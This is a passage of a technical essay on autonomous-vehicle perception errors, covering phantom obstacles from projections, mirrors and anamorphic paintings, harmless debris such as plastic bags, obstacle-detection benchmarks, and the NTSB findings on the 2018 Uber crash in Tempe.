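These tests prove that products then on sale could make this error, but they do not show how often it happened. Sunlight would wash out a projected figure, so the pedestrian test also provides little evidence about sunny highways. Slowing by 4 mph is much milder than an emergency stop, and Tesla has since replaced the perception software.

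Lidar does not detect figures projected onto the road as obstacles, because it measures the flat surface underneath them. But a mirror can make it record an object in the wrong place. The lidar pulse bounces off the mirror to another object and returns by the same route. The sensor calculates distance from the total travel time, as if the pulse had gone straight out and back. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the reflected object is 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a point 9 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be only empty road.

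Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this on a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted lidar and the driving software Autoware. With a safety driver aboard, the car drove itself at 8 km/h towards a turn beside a roadside mirror. It stopped whenever the mirror's reflection of the car's own body created a phantom obstacle in its path. Depending on the mirror's angle, the phantom appeared either early, and the car stopped before the turn, or at very close range, and the car stopped abruptly partway through.

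The detector labelled the phantom a car with 65 percent confidence with a medium-sized mirror and 74 percent with a large one. With the smallest mirror, it labelled the phantom "unknown", but the later stages still treated it as an obstacle. The detector also labelled the phantom "unknown" when the large mirror was set at 60 degrees, and the car made a full stop. A higher confidence threshold would have done little to prevent that stop, because Autoware also brakes for lidar points that it cannot identify.

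Mirrors can hide real obstacles as well as create false ones. In tests with the Kia parked, a mirror in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the lidar data completely, and the software marked the space as free.

The experiments used one family of lidar sensors in dry weather at little more than walking speed. They show that a reflection can cause a complete driving system to stop a real car, but the risk at highway speed remains untested.

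### What only simulations have shown

The rear-end crash in the mirror study happened in CARLA, a driving simulator, not in the tests with the Kia. The leading car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about one second, a deceleration of roughly 7 m/s², and the following car could not stop in time. The cars collided with all three mirror arrangements tested. The result depended on the formula used to add false lidar points, which was fitted to the outdoor measurements, and on how closely and attentively the simulated follower drove.

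*MirrorGuard*, which shares three of its five authors with the earlier study, repeated the test with a more exact simulation of reflected laser beams and with Autoware controlling the car. The car stopped for the phantom in every drive without a defense, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind. In the simulated highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, an inserted phantom triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of runs, and the headway fell below 1.2 seconds after 38.7 percent of the false stops.

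In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used the CARLA driving simulator to study anamorphic pictures, which are distorted paintings on the road that look three-dimensional from one position. Their picture looked like a vehicle from the height of an approaching car's camera. They designed it using one detector and tested it on four others.

| Detector | Highest confidence | Distance at which success first peaked | Average success from 3 to 9 metres |
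|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.99 | 8 m | 71% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.99 | 7 m | 52% |
| SSD | 0.95 | 7 m | 54% |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 6 m | 27% |

Shuvo and Hossain attribute RetinaNet's lower figure to weaker detection in general, including of real objects, rather than to greater robustness. The illusion's average success rate was 71 percent in sunshine, 56 percent in rain and 63 percent at night, so unlike a projected figure, it did not depend on darkness.

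The researchers also examined why YOLOv5 responded to the picture. The model relied most on the wheels and rear edge of the painted car, and its internal responses to the painting and to an ordinary picture of a car had a correlation of about 0.97. This fits the explanation that detectors add up familiar local patterns without checking that they belong to a solid object. The evidence is not very strong, however, because the painting was made from a photograph of a car, and the comparison averaged each response over the whole image, which hides differences in where the patterns appeared.

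At 40 mph, a car covers the 8-metre detection range in 0.45 seconds, so a half-second persistence check would not finish until the car had driven over the painting. Without such a check, the car could begin to brake but would pass over the painting long before it stopped, and the danger would come from traffic behind. The CARLA tests measured detections, and a separate traffic simulation then assumed that a detection would cause hard braking. The study did not include tests with a real car or a painting on a real road.

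### From deception to accident

Researchers trying to deceive a car choose the picture, the place and often the lighting, so a success shows that the car can make the error, but not how often it would do so by accident. In an early version of the projection study, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this general kind outside research. Deliberate deception is therefore unlikely to explain the thousands of slowdowns that Tesla owners reported around that time and soon after.

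Accidental phantoms are usually less convincing than deliberate ones, but a car has far more opportunities to encounter one. Suppose a car passes 1,000 shadows an hour and brakes for one in 100,000. It would brake once every 100 hours of driving, often enough for an owner to complain. A test of 50 shadows, or even 5,000, would probably miss the problem.

Of these deceptions, pictures of people are the most likely to occur by accident. Posters and shop windows already contain them, and the EuroCity detector mistook them for pedestrians without anyone trying to fool it. Accidental mirror effects are less likely because, although glass, wet roads and glossy car bodies all reflect lidar pulses, the car stops only if the angles happen to place the reflection in the car's path. Anamorphic pictures are the least likely to arise by chance, since few road markings look like a car from a particular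 distance.

Accidental and deliberate phantoms can also need different defences. A persistence check would reject a stop sign that flashes for an eighth of a second, but it would be much less effective against a bridge's shadow, which may stay in view for several seconds and return at the same place every sunny afternoon.

### Cues that expose a phantom

*Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) points out that a reflection in one frame may be gone from the next, so tracking can remove the false detection. In the simulated highway runs, 72.6 percent of the phantoms that triggered emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring detections to last that long would have prevented those false stops, but a car travelling at 30 metres a second would also have braked 9 metres later for real obstacles.

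Even if a phantom persists, its shape should change differently from a real obstacle's as the car approaches. A shadow lies along the road, so its near and far edges are at different distances, while an upright object is at roughly the same distance from top to bottom. Suppose a noise barrier's shadow covers the road from 90 to 180 metres ahead. To a camera 1.4 metres above a level road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the shadow is 7.8 pixels tall, the same as a solid object 0.7 metres tall at 90 metres. After half a second at 30 metres a second, the shadow would be 10.2 pixels tall and the object 9.3, a difference too small to measure reliably.

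The difference becomes obvious once the shadow begins only 30 metres ahead. In another half second, its image and that of a similar-looking solid object would move about 10 pixels apart. But a car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed needs 64 metres to stop, so if it waits for clear evidence from motion, it will be too late to stop for a real object.

Stereo cameras measure distance from the disparity, which is the shift in an object's position between two images. It equals f × B / Z, where f is the focal length, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the object. For cameras 30 centimetres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the disparity is 15 pixels at 20 metres, and a half-pixel error puts the object between 19.4 and 20.7 metres away. This is accurate enough to show that a long shadow lies flat. At 90 metres, the disparity is only 3.3 pixels, and the same error gives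 a range of 78 to 106 metres. Stereo also needs visible detail to match between the two images, which a uniformly dark patch may lack. A life-size poster of a person is difficult to tell from a real person even at 20 metres, because a body is only about 30 centimetres deep, which is less than the measurement error.

A second type of sensor can expose a shadow from much farther away, because neither radar nor lidar detects a solid object there. It helps less with a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, because radar detects the bus and the software may take this as confirmation that the pedestrian is real. When a mirror makes lidar detect a car that isn't there, the camera can expose the error because its image shows no car at that position. But Yahia and colleagues warn that a simple rule of ignoring lidar detections that the camera doesn't confirm would also discard real obstacles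 at night, when lidar detects them and the camera does not. They also pointed a thermal camera at the phantom car's position and found no heat source. Hot weather makes a real car's heat harder to distinguish from its surroundings, and rain or dirt can cover the lens.

Lidar data can also contain evidence of a mirror. *MirrorGuard* looks for a large flat surface with points apparently behind it, which an opaque mirror should make impossible. It then checks whether those points are unusually dim, since the pulse loses energy at both reflections. On recordings from the Kia tests, it removed 96.3 percent of the phantom's points and only 483 of 22.9 million others. The software needs several scans to confirm a phantom, so it holds back data from behind a suspected mirror for at least half a second. In simulation, making the phantom about twice as bright lowered the removal rate from 98.7 to 81.6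 percent. The tests did not cover curved mirrors or bad weather.

Neural networks trained to find the same phantoms had more trouble with unfamiliar cases. One removed 98.4 percent of the phantom points when its training included recordings of mirrors at the same angle as in the test, but only 50 percent when it did not. When trained only on simulated examples, it removed about 3 percent. *MirrorGuard*'s rules worked at every angle tested because they are based on how flat mirrors reflect light rather than on collected examples.

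Scene context is the cue that people use most easily. A pedestrian should be standing on the ground, so a system can reject one on a third-floor billboard. This check does not remove shadows, which are on the ground. Another test uses the horizon. From a camera 1.4 metres above a level road, the head of a 1.7-metre adult should appear above the horizon, while a flat marking on the road cannot. But a rule that rejects every pedestrian entirely below the horizon would also reject small children, and could reject adults standing lower down a hill.

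Nassi and colleagues built a system that judges whether a road sign is real from its light, surface, surroundings and apparent depth. In a test on about 5,000 images, it detected 99.4 percent of phantom signs with no false positives. A car examines far more objects than that, so a small error rate could still cause regular mistakes. Because the system learned from projected signs filmed at night, it may work less well on shadows in daylight.

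Adding cues may help little when a detector is already good. Zhang and colleagues found that information about surroundings improved an older detector by about five percentage points but the best one hardly at all. Motion between frames, which had improved an older detector by eight points, improved the best by only one. Context is also least reliable when something unusual happens. A person lying on a motorway is in an unlikely place and posture, so a system that relies too heavily on context could dismiss that person as a phantom.

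## Plastic bags and other objects that are there but harmless

When a car brakes for a plastic bag drifting across the road, its sensors have correctly detected an object. The error comes afterwards, when the software classifies the object and assesses whether hitting it would matter. Lidar can show that a shadow only looks like an obstacle, but because a bag has a real surface, lidar may only increase the software's confidence that something is in the way.

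Whether hitting an object would do harm depends largely on its mass. At 30 metres a second, a 10-gram bag hits the car with a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 4.5 joules, about the same as a football dropped from one metre. For a 15-kilogram concrete block of similar size, the figure is 6,750 joules. A car therefore can't ignore all debris. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 US crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

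### A bag in a list without bags

A detector with a fixed list of classes has to put a bag into one of them. Suppose the list contains only pedestrian, cyclist and car. Many networks add up the evidence z for each class and convert it into shares that sum to 1 with the softmax formula:

share of class i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z) over all classes)

If the evidence is 1 for pedestrian, 0 for cyclist and −0.5 for car, the shares are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Evidence of −4, −5 and −5.5 would give the same shares, because only the differences between the classes affect the result. The 0.63 therefore means that the bag looks more like a pedestrian than like a cyclist or a car, but it may not look much like a pedestrian.

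Developers usually add a background class for everything the car should ignore. If a plastic bag ends up in this class, the car correctly drives over it. But a concrete block has no class of its own either, and it could end up in the background class too.

The alternative is to let the software label an object "unknown". One simple method subtracts the largest share from 1, which gives the bag an unknown score of 0.37. This works only if the network spreads its shares across several classes for an unfamiliar object, and often it doesn't. Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on roads and recorded them with lidar. Their network labelled a chair as a type of vehicle with high certainty, and they report that it commonly labelled large unfamiliar objects as vehicles or pedestrians.

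Aurora (2021), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a system that first matches as many sensor measurements as it can to known objects, scenery or exhaust. It groups the rest into "generic objects" and tracks them without identifying them. In Aurora's example, the vehicle stops for a box that falls from a pickup truck. The method would also produce a generic object for a bag, so the software would still have to decide whether to stop.

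### Surfaces without mass

Lidar records where a surface is, but not what lies behind it. The returning pulse doesn't measure weight, whether it comes from an inflated bag or a rock. The strength of the reflection gives some information about the material, but it also varies with dirt, moisture and the angle of the surface.

In cold weather, water vapour in a car's exhaust condenses into droplets that reflect laser pulses. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) found that the exhaust behind these reflections does not obstruct driving, but the reflections can create ghost objects, both next to vehicles and on their own. *Robust 3D Object Detection in Cold Weather Conditions* (2022) adds that exhaust can make a detector misjudge the size and direction of the vehicle that produced it. If the software mistakes two metres of exhaust for part of the car ahead,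 it will measure the gap as two metres too short. The paper attributes these errors to a shortage of examples, since most public driving datasets were recorded in good weather, and proposes adding artificial exhaust clouds to the training data.

A bag also changes shape. Suppose it is 60 centimetres wide in one frame and crumples to 25 centimetres by the next, a tenth of a second later, while its left edge stays still. The centre of the detector's box moves 17.5 centimetres, equivalent to 1.75 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. A tracker smooths out some of this movement by averaging over several frames, but it may still predict that a bag at the roadside is about to enter the lane, and a gust of wind could briefly blow it there.

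### Finding anything on the road

Aurora's generic objects, like Autoware's unidentified groups of lidar points, can represent anything that occupies the road. Software that looks for occupied space this way finds more real debris, but it also reports more harmless objects and more obstacles where the road is empty.

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues published an early test of this approach in *Lost and Found* (2016). They filmed 37 types of object on roads with a pair of cameras and wrote software that looked for upright surfaces instead of particular classes of object. At a setting that produced about three false detections per frame, the software detected roughly 40 percent of the average obstacle's area. It reported obstacles as narrow vertical strips, so one false obstacle could count as several false detections.

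*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) compared more methods on 327 road images containing 388 obstacles, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. These are four of its results, with a lenient rule for how well a detection had to cover an obstacle:

| What the method flags | Obstacles missed | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Regions resembling those that annotators left unclassified (void classifier) | 350 | 350 |
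| Regions that fit no known class well (maximum softmax) | 255 | 1,494 |
| Regions statistically unlike the training streets (embedding density) | 145 | 10,972 |
| Unfamiliar regions, after training to be unsure about unfamiliar objects (maximized entropy) | 136 | 151 |

Embedding density found 205 more obstacles than the void classifier but reported over 10,000 more false ones, bringing its total to about 34 false obstacles per image. The paper attributes much of the trouble with embedding density to road surfaces that differed from those in its training images. Maximized entropy missed slightly fewer obstacles than embedding density and reported only 151 false ones, so it had a better trade-off curve, not just a different threshold. It still missed more than a third of the obstacles.

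Results on this benchmark have since improved. Researchers usually lower the threshold until a method finds 95 percent of the obstacle pixels, then report the percentage of ordinary road pixels it flags by mistake. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists rates of 0.05 to 0.5 percent for methods published since 2023, compared with 12.7 percent for one from 2022. The paper's own method has a rate of 0.07 percent.

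A rate this low can still mean several false obstacles per image. If the road fills a third of a 1920 × 1080 image, it covers about 690,000 pixels, and 0.07 percent of that is about 480 pixels. The smallest obstacles in the benchmark cover about 50 pixels, so the errors could form nine false obstacles of that size. They could also form a harmless fringe around one real obstacle, and the pixel rate would be the same.

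The rates also vary widely from one test to another. A method called RbA, which flags regions that every known class rejects, has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent in Mu and colleagues' comparison. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, measured 94.4 percent for it on video from Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues list 6.3 percent for it on a selection of images from the same recordings, so part of the variation must come from how each group trained and scored the method. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted RbA to lidar and got 100 percent. The five methods they tested had rates from 58 to 100 percent, even though the test covered only objects within 50 metres that had at least five lidar points on them. A typical scan had around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belonged to the unexpected object.

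Rai and colleagues tested whether video would help, because a method that looks at each frame separately may flag an obstacle in one frame and lose it in the next. They scored consistency out of 100, with full marks for labelling obstacle and road correctly throughout a sequence. On Lost and Found, their best video method scored 54. A simple single-frame method scored 52, ahead of the three other video methods, so using several frames did not always give steadier results. However, the best video method had a false-positive rate of 6.2 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the best single-frame method. If a detector keeps losing real debris between frames, a persistence check would delay braking for it.

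A method with a perfect score on these benchmarks could still make a car brake for a bag. In the road-obstacle part of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, any object surrounded by drivable road counts as an obstacle, so flagging a stuffed toy is a correct detection. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* notes that all 31 types of object in that dataset have the same label. Pinggera and colleagues made a limited distinction by excluding objects lower than 5 centimetres from their results as non-hazardous. Height is a reasonable criterion for a plank, but an inflated bag can be 40 centimetres tall and harmless, while a low piece of jagged metal can puncture a tyre.

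### Deciding whether to hit it

To judge danger, software needs labels based on what would happen if the car hit an object. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides objects in a car's path into "passable" ones, which it can drive over, and "impassable" ones, which it must steer around. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) uses an object's size and rigidity to estimate whether a collision is likely to damage property or injure someone. A sensor can measure size, but the software has to infer rigidity from what the object appears to be made of. This is hard for a cardboard box, which looks the same whether it is empty or full of books.

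Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a system that judges which objects a truck needs to avoid. A learned "avoidance score" combines an object's dimensions, estimated material and motion, so that the truck avoids a concrete block but does not swerve for a small plastic bag. In one example, the software classified a tumbleweed as soft. If traffic prevented a lane change, the truck could run over it, which is safer than emergency braking. In another example, near El Paso, the software gave a high score to a charred trailer that partly blocked the lane, although its training had not included one.

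Aurora chose these examples and does not say how often the score is wrong. To show how reliable the score is, the company would need to publish both how often the truck brakes or swerves for harmless objects and how often it judges dangerous objects safe to hit. The second error is more serious. The press reported that Uber had tuned its software to ignore objects such as plastic bags.

Other accounts from developers are no more informative about rates. Aurora warned in 2021 that its software might mistake a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle and stop the vehicle suddenly, but did not say whether this had happened on the road. Waymo (2020) described a tool for searching its driving logs for debris, such as plastic bags, tyre scraps or cardboard boxes. Such a search could supply training examples, but Waymo gave no figure for unnecessary braking. *Why Self-Driving Cars Fail*, a summary of a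 Google report by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, mentions overhanging branches that the software sensed as an obstacle. It lists 341 occasions on which a human driver took over, 272 of them because the technology failed, but does not give the number that involved branches. Steam and blowing leaves probably cause similar errors, but none of these accounts gives a rate for them.

Location can help a detector judge whether some objects are hazards. Mu and colleagues note that a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and hazardous in the lane. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a false-positive rate on road obstacles 2.43 percentage points lower than an earlier method's, and credits a location-based filter for much of its improvement over that method. Mu and colleagues built location into the training by pasting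 ordinary roadside objects onto the road in more than 6,000 images. This should make a detector less dependent on unusual textures, but it also trains the detector to treat everything in the lane as a hazard, including harmless plastic bags.

Several researchers have used vision-language models, which connect images with text and so can draw on general knowledge, such as that bags are light. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) used this approach to find unfamiliar objects and outperformed older methods based on a network's confidence, which scored below 12 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) had a language model rank the objects in a scene from most to least hazardous. A ranking does not determine whether the car should brake, because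 some object comes first even on a harmless road. The model's instructions also counted debris and anything blocking the road as hazards, which could include a bag.

*Vision and Language* (2026) reports that the difficult part is reliably turning descriptions into safe driving. In its experiments, safety improved when people wrote constraints for the planner in ordinary language. Giving the planner a general summary of the scene was less promising, and the paper suggests linking the language to particular objects instead. In *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling*, Bheemaiah and Yang (2025) claim that a simulated car used material properties to drive over a plastic bag. However, they gave the software the object's name, and their results do not distinguish driving into an object from stopping for it.

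### A bag or a child at 60 metres

Suppose a car detects a pale object, about 75 centimetres tall and 45 wide, in its lane 60 metres ahead. It could be an inflated bag or a crouching child. The car could brake at once or get closer and gather more data.

The time available depends on speed. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 7 m/s², a car travelling at v m/s needs 0.3v + v²/14 metres to stop.

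| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance left for waiting | Time left for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 18 m | 42 m | 3.0 s |
| 70 km/h | 33 m | 27 m | 1.4 s |
| 90 km/h | 52 m | 8 m | 0.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 63 m | none | none |

At 100 km/h, the car would hit the object at about 25 km/h even if it braked immediately. At 50 km/h, it has three seconds to gather more data about the object. At 70 km/h and ten frames a second, it travels almost 2 metres between frames.

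At 60 metres, the object is about 12 pixels tall in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. That is enough to show its colour and its place on the road, but probably not a face or hands. A lidar that sends a pulse every 0.2 degrees, horizontally and vertically, gets about eight points back, which is enough to rule out a shadow but not to reveal a shape.

Radar may add a clue about what the object is made of. A child's body reflects radio waves much better than thin, dry plastic does, so a clear echo makes a child more likely. But a bag with a drinks can inside also returns an echo. The echo from a small child close to the ground may be hard to separate from those of the road and nearby objects, so a car can't safely keep going just because its radar detects no echo.

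At 45 metres, 0.8 seconds later, the lidar has about 14 points on the object, and the camera has recorded seven or eight more frames. The software can now check whether the outline flutters or the object drifts with the wind. Such movement suggests a bag, but a still object could be a bag that has caught on something or a frightened child.

The car has to decide whether to brake when it is 33 metres from the object. At that distance, the object is about 23 pixels tall in the camera image and has about 25 lidar points on it, perhaps enough to distinguish a head and back from crumpled plastic. If the car waits another half second and the object is a child, it will hit the child at 42 km/h. Even if the software now assigns a 90 percent probability to the object being a bag, a 10 percent chance that it is a child is far too high for the car to keep driving.

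The car can also slow gently while it gathers evidence, much like the planner Taş and Stiller proposed. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for the first second, it loses only 7 km/h. After that second it has about 15 metres left before it must brake hard, compared with 8 metres if it had kept its speed.

At motorway speeds, the car needs to start gathering evidence much farther away. Aurora says its lidar can see more than 450 metres ahead, which gives a truck at 65 mph about 15 seconds, but the company does not say how far away its software can tell a bag from a child.

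## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the suppression of false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car never braked hard, partly because Uber's developers had programmed it to hold back emergency braking in case of a false alarm.

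The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the car's speed and the software's classification of Herzberg at each step.

### From detection to impact

The car was in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. In the table below, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car just short of her.

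| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Distance | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | 99 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | stationary or along the left lane | 72 to 52 m | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
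| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | 48 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 4 m | 46 m/s² |

During the first three seconds, the car could have avoided hitting her by braking no harder than in many of the false slowdowns that Tesla owners reported. The software did not judge a collision imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and by 0.2 seconds before impact no car could have stopped in time. The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph before it hit her, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

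### How the software lost her path

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

This made a walking person very hard to follow. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is difficult to tell from an error in measuring position. In three seconds, the same person moves 4.2 metres, about the width of one of this road's lanes. The sensor data was sufficient to show that Herzberg was crossing, but the software kept deleting the record of her movement. When a classification lasted for a moment, the assumed goal outweighed the short history, so the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

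The software also treated every object labelled "other" as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. This is a reasonable way to handle a box at the roadside, since developers can't say where an unidentified object is likely to go. But 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled Herzberg "other" while she was partly in the car's lane and still walking. It planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was moving, and 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

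The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also did not assume that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it consistently recognised them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and trained for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

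### One second without braking

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up, called jerk, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. Without alerting the human operator, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

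If the hazard was still there after one second, the software calculated whether braking within the limits could avoid the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Under these rules, deceleration rising at 5 m/s³ took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so a car travelling at 44 mph needed about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the software recognised a stationary obstacle less than 2.1 seconds ahead, the car could not stop within the limits, and waiting another second made this worse. Hard braking could follow the pause only if the situation had eased, for instance because the obstacle had started to move away. The rules therefore prevented a hard stop for an obstacle that appeared suddenly 30 metres ahead, which may well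 be a phantom but could also be a real person.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the pause because false alarms might cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". It had some reason to worry about sudden stops. Between September 2016 and the crash, other vehicles hit Uber's test cars 33 times while the test cars were driving themselves, 25 times from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed needless braking, or how often the software raised false alarms. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, inferred in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* (2018) that false alarms were frequent, and argued that a car that regularly brakes hard for "ghosts" is neither safe nor pleasant.

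In Tempe, the car travelled almost 19 of its last 22 metres before impact during the pause. Without the pause, it still would not have braked hard, because the collision was already unavoidable within Uber's limits. It would only have given an alert and begun to slow gradually one second sooner.

### What braking could have achieved

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 metres from the point where it hit Herzberg. A car that starts at speed v and immediately decelerates at a over a distance d hits at a speed of √(v² − 2ad). The speeds below come from this formula, adjusted where the braking builds up gradually.

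| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Only the planned slowing for the turn (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | stops about 1.5 m short |

The limit on jerk therefore mattered more than the limit on deceleration. The 35 mph figure assumes the braking built up from zero. If the braking had added to the slowing already under way for the turn, the impact speed would have been closer to 30 mph.

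These results also depend heavily on the car's initial speed. If the car had been travelling at 40 mph and started braking the same 1.2 seconds away, it would have hit at about 10 mph with immediate braking at 7 m/s², or 31 mph with the slow build-up.

The last row uses the 0.92 g that Tempe police found the car could achieve on this road. Brakes take time to respond, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin. Braking that fails to prevent a collision can still make it much less severe, because a car at 18 mph has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph.

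Braking also gives a pedestrian longer to get out of the way. Volvo simulated how the XC90's factory-fitted AEB would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car missed her because she had walked past by the time it arrived. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result in a track test, where an ordinary XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

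Uber's car had this AEB system too, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

### The operator as the safeguard

That left it to the operator in the driver's seat to avoid a collision. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

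The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It wrote that briefly suppressing an action might be technically reasonable in an experimental system that makes errors, but that doing so and also not braking to soften a crash reduced safety.

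Uber's safeguard depended on a person monitoring the automation. The NTSB cites research showing that people do this poorly and miss more failures when failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had switched from two operators per car to one. Even an attentive operator would have had no signal that the car had detected an emergency and was withholding the brakes. An operator who expected the car to brake might have waited for it to do so, and lost part of the second that the pause was meant to provide.

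### The report about plastic bags

On 7 May 2018, more than a year before the NTSB finished its investigation, the news site The Information published a different explanation from unnamed sources. According to the passage quoted in Templeton's *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (2018), Uber executives believed the company had tuned its software to react less to harmless objects in the car's path, such as a floating plastic bag. One source said the tuning "went too far". Meyer's *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash* (2018) reports that Uber declined to discuss the details while the NTSB was investigating.

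The NTSB's final report describes software that tracked Herzberg until impact but misjudged where she was going. The agency's timeline contains no step at which the software dismissed her as a bag or other harmless debris. Templeton noticed that the preliminary report of May 2018 didn't mention one either, and thought the agency would not have left out such an important fact.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites The Information's Amir Efrati, whose two anonymous sources said that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. That change resembles the rule that ignored any "other" object outside the car's path, and people inside Uber might have described that rule as a filter for bags. The NTSB's account is better evidence of how the software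 failed because it is based on recorded data, though Uber supplied that data and took part in the technical inquiry.

The sources agree more closely about the motive. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Streetsblog, says that Uber disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The Information, excerpted in Hot Air's *Self-driving Uber involved in fatal crash sensed pedestrian but did not react* (2018), added that Uber wanted a comfortable ride and that recent passengers in Waymo and Cruise cars had described sudden braking with no threat in sight.

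### What a persistence check costs

Action suppression was a persistence check at the last possible stage, after the software had judged a collision imminent. Such checks usually come earlier, in the tracker, and they work very well against brief errors. If something harmless causes a false detection in 1 percent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of five false detections in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

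Real objects have to pass the same check, and those that are harder to detect take longer to pass it. If the detector finds an object in 90 percent of frames, it takes 6.9 frames on average to find it five times in a row. If it finds the object in only 70 percent of frames, perhaps because the object is a person in dark clothing at night, the average is 16.5 frames, or 1.65 seconds at ten frames a second.

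Developers can relax the rule to require, say, three detections in any five frames. The system then accepts the person in dark clothing as real in 84 percent of five-frame periods, compared with 17 percent under the strict rule. The chance that it accepts the brief error rises to about one in 100,000 per period.

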